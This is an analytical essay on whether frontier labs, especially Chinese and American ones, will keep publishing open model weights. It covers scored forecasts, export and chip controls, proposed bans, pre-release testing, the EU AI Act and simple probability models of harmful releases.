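The clampdown that observers have expected since January 2025 hasn't come. A common rule of thumb gives a policy that has lasted 23 months a 23/(23 + 12), or 66 percent, chance of lasting another twelve. The October draft seems a good reason to raise that to perhaps 75 percent for automatic licences. Most of the remaining probability should go to review, because Chinese scholars have proposed it and it would preserve some of the influence that open models bring. In the summer the ministry discussed barring public release, so closure should get some probability too.

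| Branch | Chance | Each lab's chance of publishing | Chance that all four stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic licences | 75% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Review | 20% | 50% | 6% if decisions are separate, 50% if officials give every lab the same answer |
| Closure | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| **Overall** | | **70%** | **6% or 15%** |

These are illustrative judgements. The 80 percent is the estimate for Moonshot above, applied to all four labs for simplicity, although Alibaba's chance is probably lower. The result depends heavily on how officials would review the models. If they judged each model separately, closure would account for most of the risk of losing all four labs. If they applied one standard to similar models, review would account for twice as much of that risk as closure, even though each lab would still have an even chance of approval.

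Webster suggests that either the cyberattack discussed earlier or a laboratory demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen could move Beijing from one branch to another. Officials might respond by requiring developers to remove hazardous training data instead of stopping publication. After a serious incident, they might stop only the most advanced releases. Chinese experts also told him that American labs will probably run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a coming release, even if that model had caused no harm.

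The most useful routine sign may be how long a lab waits to release a model's weights after the model goes on sale. For recent Chinese flagship models whose weights came out, the wait was two weeks or less. A three-month wait at one lab might have commercial reasons, but the same wait at two labs at once would suggest government review.

### Published forecasts of capability

The most precise forecast was Dborin's (2026) *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin extended that trend to the date when the lag would reach zero. On that date, the lag was still about three months by Raschka's count on the Progress Index.

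Dborin had seen the weakness in the line, and he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, but the lag had grown on most of the other benchmarks. The forecast based on the flat average came much closer to the result than the headline forecast did. Both forecasts covered only capability and did not consider whether the lab with the best model would publish it.

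It is easy to make the same mistake with other trend lines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones on the length of tasks they can complete, and finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That could happen, but only if open developers keep improving their models faster than the firms they are following.

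The forecasting group Sentinel did better by giving a range. In April 2026, its forecasters on average expected an open model to match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos on 15 December, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. Judged on cyber skills alone, an open model reached that level between late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sentinel later gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. A closed model would also count, so that forecast does not help predict whether weights will be published.

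Some market forecasts of the lag look badly out of date. A page of related questions on Manifold from early 2026 showed a 74 percent chance that open models would remain at least a year behind, when Epoch measured the lag at about four months. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* forecasts a lag of 21.6 months in 2030. It carefully defines both release dates and what counts as a match, but it seems to have had only five traders, so its forecast is weak evidence.

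### Published forecasts of decisions

Forecasts of whether a firm will publish are rarer. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted in October 2025 that a major lab would lean "back into open-sourcing frontier models" to win over the Trump administration. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* then set a fairly strict test for that prediction, which required a major frontier lab to release, or commit to releasing, a model at or near the frontier and explicitly tie the decision to American competitiveness or policy.

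State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as a hit, citing new weights from Poolside and Nvidia, a commitment from the start-up Reflection AI, and support for open weights from major labs. This evidence barely meets the test, because Poolside and Reflection are hardly major frontier labs and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Meta is a much better example, because its August promise came with what Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) calls a "coordinated media blitz" for American open models. The prediction seems right about the decision, though nobody has shown that the motive was to please the administration.

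*2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, had given this prediction a 15 percent chance. It counted at most five labs as major and ruled out Meta because Meta was "already open", which left Elon Musk's xAI as the only realistic candidate. Its reasoning about the other labs was sound, but it treated Meta's policy as fixed, and Meta changed that policy twice within a year.

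Where forecasters gave probabilities, the Brier score measures their accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a constant 50 percent scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, averaged 0.081 on different questions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The table adds two markets on OpenAI, one of them from Manifold's *What will be true of OpenAI’s open-weight model?*, and one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*.

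| Forecast | About | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes an open-weight model before September 2025 (Manifold, July 2025) | Decision | 88% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The same, shortly before the release (Manifold) | Decision | 97% | Yes | 0.001 |
| A major lab returns to open models to win over the administration (*2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*) | Decision | 15% | Yes, by the report's own grading | 0.72, or 0.02 if no |
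| The same, according to the AI model GPT-5-Pro | Decision | 22% | Yes, by the same grading | 0.61, or 0.05 if no |
| OpenAI publishes another open model by the end of 2026 (Manifold) | Decision | 70% | None known by early December | 0.09 if yes, 0.49 if no |
| An open model beats Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026 (Manifold) | Capability | 86% | Yes, on its loose terms | 0.02 |

The good scores on OpenAI's release are less impressive because the company had already promised the model. The prices were also inconsistent. Traders on a related question put the chance that OpenAI would publish weights by the end of the year at only 84 percent, though that should have been at least as likely as publishing before September. Different rules might explain the gap, and thin trading probably contributed. The essay's score on the *State of AI* prediction depends more on the grader's decision than on anything the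 forecasters did, because that decision moves the score from excellent to terrible.

DGA Group's *2026 AI Decrypted Report* (2026), a consultancy's January outlook, predicted that American labs would "open more" while Chinese labs led in spreading their models. The first part looked doubtful in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed, but both parts look right in December, after the releases from Meta and Amazon and with Qwen far ahead in downloads. The headline prediction would have been hard to prove wrong because it names neither a lab nor a measure.

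### Nathan Lambert's bets

Nathan Lambert's mid-2026 list of beliefs in Interconnects is broader than any of these and has no probabilities to score. He expected open labs to keep pace on established benchmarks, and they have. He also thought closed models were more robust than open ones with similar scores. Kimi's score fell when Artificial Analysis moved towards private questions, which supports his view, although the subjects of the questions also changed.

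He expected repeated calls to ban open models, and thought a ban would be impossible in practice. Those calls came, and according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. This shows that a ban was politically difficult, but not that it would have failed in practice. He also predicted more safety scares as stronger closed models appeared, and GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting software was at least a plausible trigger for one.

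His prediction that Chinese labs would run into funding trouble bears most directly on decisions to publish. He expected the trouble to affect their models' capability three to nine months after it began. By early December there was little sign of funding trouble, and DeepSeek had reportedly just raised a large sum. But he set no deadline, so a shortage in 2027 would still fit his prediction. Even then, he predicted weaker models, not that a lab would withhold a strong one. He also predicted that American open models would slowly regain users from early 2027, which can't be checked yet.

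### What nobody has asked

In *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), FutureSearch, a service that makes forecasts with AI, gives a 13 percent chance that an open-weight model will hold first place on a major general leaderboard for at least 25 percent of the days in 2027, with ties counting as half-days. It gives a 35 to 45 percent chance that one will hold first place briefly. The forecast considers that Western labs may protect their best models, but if no open-weight model reaches the 25 percent threshold, that result would not show whether open developers had fallen short or had kept a winning model closed.

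Expert surveys have helped little so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which concentrated on AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. None of the *State of AI Report*'s nine forecasts for 2027 is about whether a lab will publish its weights. The closest is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model, which would make them public only if the thief posted them.

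## What governments can do when few actors decide

A government that dislikes the likely outcome of a release decision can try to change it. It has five things to work on:

- the developer's payoff, by making publication more or less profitable;
- the developer's information, by testing a model before anyone can download it;
- the developer's power to act alone, by requiring permission or negotiating an agreement;
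- the number of releasers, by helping new ones or denying existing ones chips;
- everyone else's readiness, by helping hospitals, software maintainers and others to prepare.

How much one uncooperative lab matters depends on the policy. Funding software repairs does some good whatever any lab decides, but a rule that developers must ask permission no longer contains a capability once a lab the rule doesn't cover has published it.

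### The July letter and Amodei's reply

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the press reported that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies published the open letter described earlier. Axios called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

The letter, which Microsoft hosts, compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also want the law to separate ordinary distillation, which many developers use, from unlawful copying of closed models.

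Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He opposes a ban because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would mostly shield American AI companies from competition. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for war or repression, and he ranks misuse of open weights second. The greater fear applies whether or not the government publishes the weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

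Instead of a ban, he wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He would also require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through safety tests before release, while exempting weaker models from start-ups and universities. The tests would show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules as one promising method.

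Amodei and the signatories both reject a ban and want targeted action against unlawful distillation. They disagree mainly about what should happen before anyone has been hurt. The signatories' standard of demonstrated harm works better for a hosted model, which its owner can correct, than for published weights, which nobody can recall. Amodei's standard gives a lot of power to whoever writes the tests, and his statement doesn't specify what should happen to an open model that fails. Both positions also fit their holders' commercial interests. Anthropic sells only closed models, while many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products that benefit from free models. But OpenAI and Google signed even though their best models are closed, so commercial interest is a less complete explanation of the letter.

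In 2024, the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence about the added risk of open weights either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. There is more evidence now, especially on cyberattacks, but nobody has shown that a particular release did more harm than good.

### A rule that exempted published weights

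In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the requirement applied to closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for companies based in a group of trusted countries. The department believed that no existing model was large enough to qualify.

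The rule exempted published weights, however much computation had gone into training them, because the department judged that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival's closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed an export licence. A single developer anywhere in the world could therefore have loosened the controls on its competitors' closed models by publishing its own. This makes sense if computation is a good guide to ability, since there is little point in controlling a model when a better one is public. But developers differ in how efficiently they train, so the published model might have been weaker despite using more computation.

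Two days before the 15 May deadline for complying with the rule's main requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as reasons the burden on American companies and the offence to dozens of countries placed in a second tier. The bureau promised a replacement. In December 2026 an American developer still needed no export licence to publish a model's weights.

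A future law requiring a licence to publish weights might also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech either way.

### Why hosts and chips are easier to control

Export licensing depends on an exporter who can be told to apply for a licence, and there is no such person once model weights are on thousands of computers. Hosted models and advanced chips are easier to control, because a hosted model has an operator who can switch it off and a chip has a seller, a buyer and a physical location. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

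The US government can act quickly against a company that hosts its own models, as it showed on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. An essay on Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly the next day, and argues that denying rivals access to American models doesn't keep the United States ahead. GLM-5.2 could replace the disabled models for much ordinary work, but it couldn't match the cyber skills that worried officials, which open models reached only months later. The order therefore probably denied foreigners capabilities they couldn't yet get from open models, but it also badly disrupted Anthropic's customers.

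The newest controls are on chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule aimed at a common workaround, Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must now check whether their customers belong, directly or indirectly, to owners in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Sellers also need new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of the chips being passed on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licences, so the rule won't have its full effect before mid-February 2027. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*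 (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

Chip controls still work when one company breaks them, because a single careless data centre can supply only the chips it has. But they work slowly and have no effect on models that are already trained. A worse chip shortage may also push labs such as Moonshot, which already depend on other firms' computers, towards publishing their weights, even as it makes their next model harder to train. Someone who fears the spread of dangerous models could therefore see fewer strong models but a larger share of them released openly.

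Closed developers can also make copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes defences that Anthropic reported in October 2026. The company stopped users from editing conversation history to draw out Claude's reasoning, built a system to detect bulk collection, and began charging for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic says this cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99 percent. It asked other model providers and cloud platforms to do the same, because distillers who find one company harder to copy can go to another. If even one large provider declined, the others would lose much of the benefit.

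### Bans on Chinese open models

American officials have considered several ways to keep Chinese models out of the country. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists an executive order that would let US companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, an official warning against using them, and adding Chinese labs to the Entity List. Companies on that list can't receive American technology without a licence, and listing a lab could in effect cut off American access to its models. In late July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that it seemed certain the administration would list some Chinese technology companies to protect American models. By mid-October it had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou.

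Congress has focused on the AI models that the government itself uses. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Both bills were still proposals when Zhou described them.

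These measures would do little to stop attackers, who are not Pentagon software suppliers. They make more sense as protection for the government's own systems, since an agency that refuses to comply weakens only its own protection. There is some evidence that Chinese open models pose a security risk. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) cites tests that found them much easier to hijack than American ones, and says that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

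The rules would also burden private companies. A company that has built its product on Qwen would have to rebuild it or give up federal customers, and Zhou expects contractors and regulated firms to avoid Chinese models in case the rules widen. Until recently, there was often no American model of similar strength to switch to. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

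### A safe harbour and public money

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes to increase the number of American open-weight releases by offering labs protection from antitrust law in return. American labs want this protection so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation without being accused of running a cartel. A lab that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule is meant to help developers plan, which they can't do now because American open models have so far been voluntary one-off releases.

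Only labs that want the protection would have to comply. If a leading lab declined, it would lose that protection and the others could still go ahead, but their defences against distillation would have a gap. The proposal could also help with the unilateralist's curse, since labs that may legally share test results can correct one another's mistakes before a release. However, the protection has to be valuable enough to persuade labs to comply. A lab that earns billions from closed models might prefer to accept the antitrust risk, especially if it thinks that publishing even an older model would help rivals to copy it. The institute published the idea in October 2026, and it had not become law by December.

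Governments can more simply increase the number of developers releasing open weights by funding them. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model and will build on open ones, so shutting down American open-weight development would send them to Chinese models without slowing China. The signatories of the July letter asked for computing power and shared data on similar grounds. The sums so far are small by frontier standards. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. That is less than the estimated cost of training one near-frontier open model in 2026.

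Private companies have put in more. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in early October. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, so it may stay interested in open models longer than a firm that mainly sells access to a closed one. But its investment also makes part of the American supply depend on one company's strategy. A government that pays for open models can set conditions that an investor has no reason to set, such as a minimum number of years of releases.

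### Tests before release

In August 2026 the White House showed a few companies its framework for testing advanced models, but it has not published it. Developers can choose to submit a model up to 30 days before release. While officials examine the model, the company keeps it in a high-security environment, limits employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. The framework expressly excludes open models. Axios reported that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that it doesn't define either condition clearly.

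Excluding open-weight models from the framework gets the priorities backwards, at least for mistakes, because a developer can fix a model after release only if it is closed. Fortune points out that the exclusion also covers the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models that most worry Washington. The administration has a practical defence, since those labs were unlikely to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That doesn't explain leaving out Meta and Amazon, which might have taken part. Officials told companies in early August that they might include open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal, an American news site.

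A voluntary test gives useful information to the labs that take it, even if another lab refuses. But the lab that refuses can still publish a model with the capability that the others held back, which limits what the test can prevent. Amodei accepts that his compulsory version would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Bills to make testing compulsory in the United States were before Congress in early December, but none had become law.

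The American government can also test published weights without anyone's permission, as its evaluators did with GLM-5.3. By then it is too late to stop the release, but defenders can learn from the results what to expect.

### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get access to a model before others do, doesn't need a law, but the developer and those defenders have to cooperate. Anthropic ran one with Mythos Preview. The White House framework also provides for early access by "trusted partners", though in August companies still didn't know who those partners would be or whether foreign governments would qualify. Any other lab can end the window by publishing a similar model, whether or not it agreed to take part.

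Governments have more control over how fast defenders work than over how long the window lasts. The table compares doubling the window with doubling defenders' speed, using Commey's formula for the chance that defenders finish in time.

| | Baseline | Another lab close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month window | 42% | 34% |
| Six-month window | 60% | 43% |
| Three-month window, defenders twice as fast | 65% | 54% |

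Faster patching helps more than an extra three months in both columns, and the difference is larger when a rival is close, because defenders may not get those three months. Paying people to test and install patches is one of the few policies here that still helps after an unwanted release. It would do much less against biological misuse, where Amodei expects defence to take years.

### The EU's powers

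The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of truly open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American rule, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

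These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they publish, but it can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

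The power to recall a model is much weaker when its weights are open, because the Commission could make the developer take down its page and act against companies that host the model in Europe, but could not remove copies from private computers. A developer can also refuse to deal with Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use its multimodal models, though nothing technical stopped a European from downloading a copy. If a lab with no European business ignored the Act, law-abiding European companies would lose access to the model, while criminals could still use it.

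Unlike the American framework, the EU's AI Act still requires firms that want European customers to check their powerful open models for dangers. Alibaba and Meta have more to lose in Europe than a start-up does, so the Act probably has the most influence on firms with the largest businesses besides their models.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese and American governments together could bind nearly every lab at the open frontier. Of the ten developers of strong open-weight models listed at the start, six are Chinese, three are American and one, Mistral, is French. An agreement is conceivable with so few actors, though Mistral or a new lab in a third country could still publish the kind of weights the others withheld.

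The United States and China have begun general talks on AI, but no published agreement limits the release of weights. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

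Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. A promise not to publish models that can design such weapons would also be easier to check than most promises about AI, because anyone can notice when weights appear on the internet, while inspectors might never find a model trained in secret. The promise would not prevent a secret military model, which Amodei fears more.

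Whether either side would keep its word depends on how much it values the next round. In the earlier example of two rivals, each got 3 if both held back and 1 if both published, while one that published alone got 4. Suppose the same choice returns with every generation of models, and one breach ends cooperation for good. If d is the chance that there is another round, holding back is worth at least as much as publishing when

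3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + d / (1 − d),

which means d must be at least one third. That isn't demanding. But the payoffs are invented, and a government that expects one model to give it a lasting advantage would put the reward for breaking the agreement far above 4. The other side could retaliate only with its later models, because the published one would stay public.

### How many releasers are enough

People who fear losing access want many independent releasers, so that one firm's change of policy doesn't matter much. People who fear dangerous capability have reason to want few. To put numbers on this, suppose that each of N labs has a 70 percent chance of still publishing in a year, as in the forecasting example. Suppose also that all of them reach a capability whose release would do more harm than good, and that each lab still publishing has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, as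 in the example of the unilateralist's curse. If the labs decide independently,

chance that someone still publishes = 1 − 0.3ᴺ

chance of a harmful release = 1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.16)ᴺ.

The fourth column shows the second formula's results when better tests cut each lab's chance of a mistake to 5 percent. The last column shows a different case, in which the labs promise to withhold the capability and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise.

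| Labs | Someone still publishes | Harmful release | Harmful release with better tests | All keep a promise to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 11% | 4% | 90% |
| 2 | 91% | 21% | 7% | 81% |
| 3 | 97% | 30% | 10% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 45% | 16% | 59% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 70% | 30% | 35% |

Going from one lab to three adds 27 points of access and 19 points of danger, while going from three to ten adds less than 3 points of access and another 40 of danger. Three isn't necessarily the right number, though. Labs that run the same tests make similar mistakes, so the danger rises more slowly than the table shows. Extra labs also bring lower prices and models for other kinds of work, which the first column doesn't include.

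A promise among three labs is twice as likely to hold as one among ten, but it still fails more than a quarter of the time, and a single lab breaking it is enough to make the capability public. A lab is also most tempted to break the promise when all the others keep it, because the only lab with an open model of that strength would get all the attention.

Where the labs are matters as much as how many there are. Suppose there are two Chinese labs and a 20 percent chance that Beijing stops all Chinese releases, and each lab's overall chance of publishing is still 70 percent. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 79 percent. Adding a third Chinese lab raises this only to 80 percent, because the same order would stop it too. Adding an American lab instead raises it to 94 percent. The chance of a harmful release is almost the same either way, at 29 percent with the third Chinese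 lab and 30 percent with the American one.

### Policies for one fear or for both

| Policy | What it changes | For those who fear dangerous spread | For those who fear losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Number of releasers | Slow later models, not existing ones | Weaken the main suppliers |
| Ban on government use | Payoff | Does little | Costs agencies and their suppliers a choice |
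| Ban or liability for private hosts | Payoff | Deters few attackers | Removes models from ordinary companies |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Payoff, information and number of releasers | Helps if the evaluations are good | Makes American releases more regular |
| Public money for open models | Number of releasers | Adds a lab that could make a mistake | Helps most where other labs share a government |
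| Compulsory tests | Information and power to act alone | Help wherever they apply | Help or harm, depending on how many good models they block |
| Defender-first window | Readiness | Reduces the damage if no rival publishes | Delays access |
| Faster patching | Readiness | Reduces the damage from any release | Costs nothing |
| Narrow US–China agreement | Power to act alone | Helps most, while both sides keep it | Costs little if it stays narrow |

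Faster patching helps both groups with hardly any conflict between them, and good tests do almost as well. In the example, five labs with better tests are less likely to publish something harmful than two labs with ordinary tests, and users are almost certain to keep at least one source. Broad bans are the hardest to justify to either group, because they take models only from people who obey the law.

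Restrictions that bind only American labs are a harder case. In the example with two Chinese labs and an American one, barring the American lab from publishing anything would cut the chance of a harmful release from 30 to 21 percent, but it would also cut the chance that anyone publishes from 94 to 79 percent. If the American lab instead had to pass a test that cut its mistakes to 5 percent and let its safe models through, the chance of a harmful release would be 24 percent and the chance that anyone publishes would stay at 94 percent.
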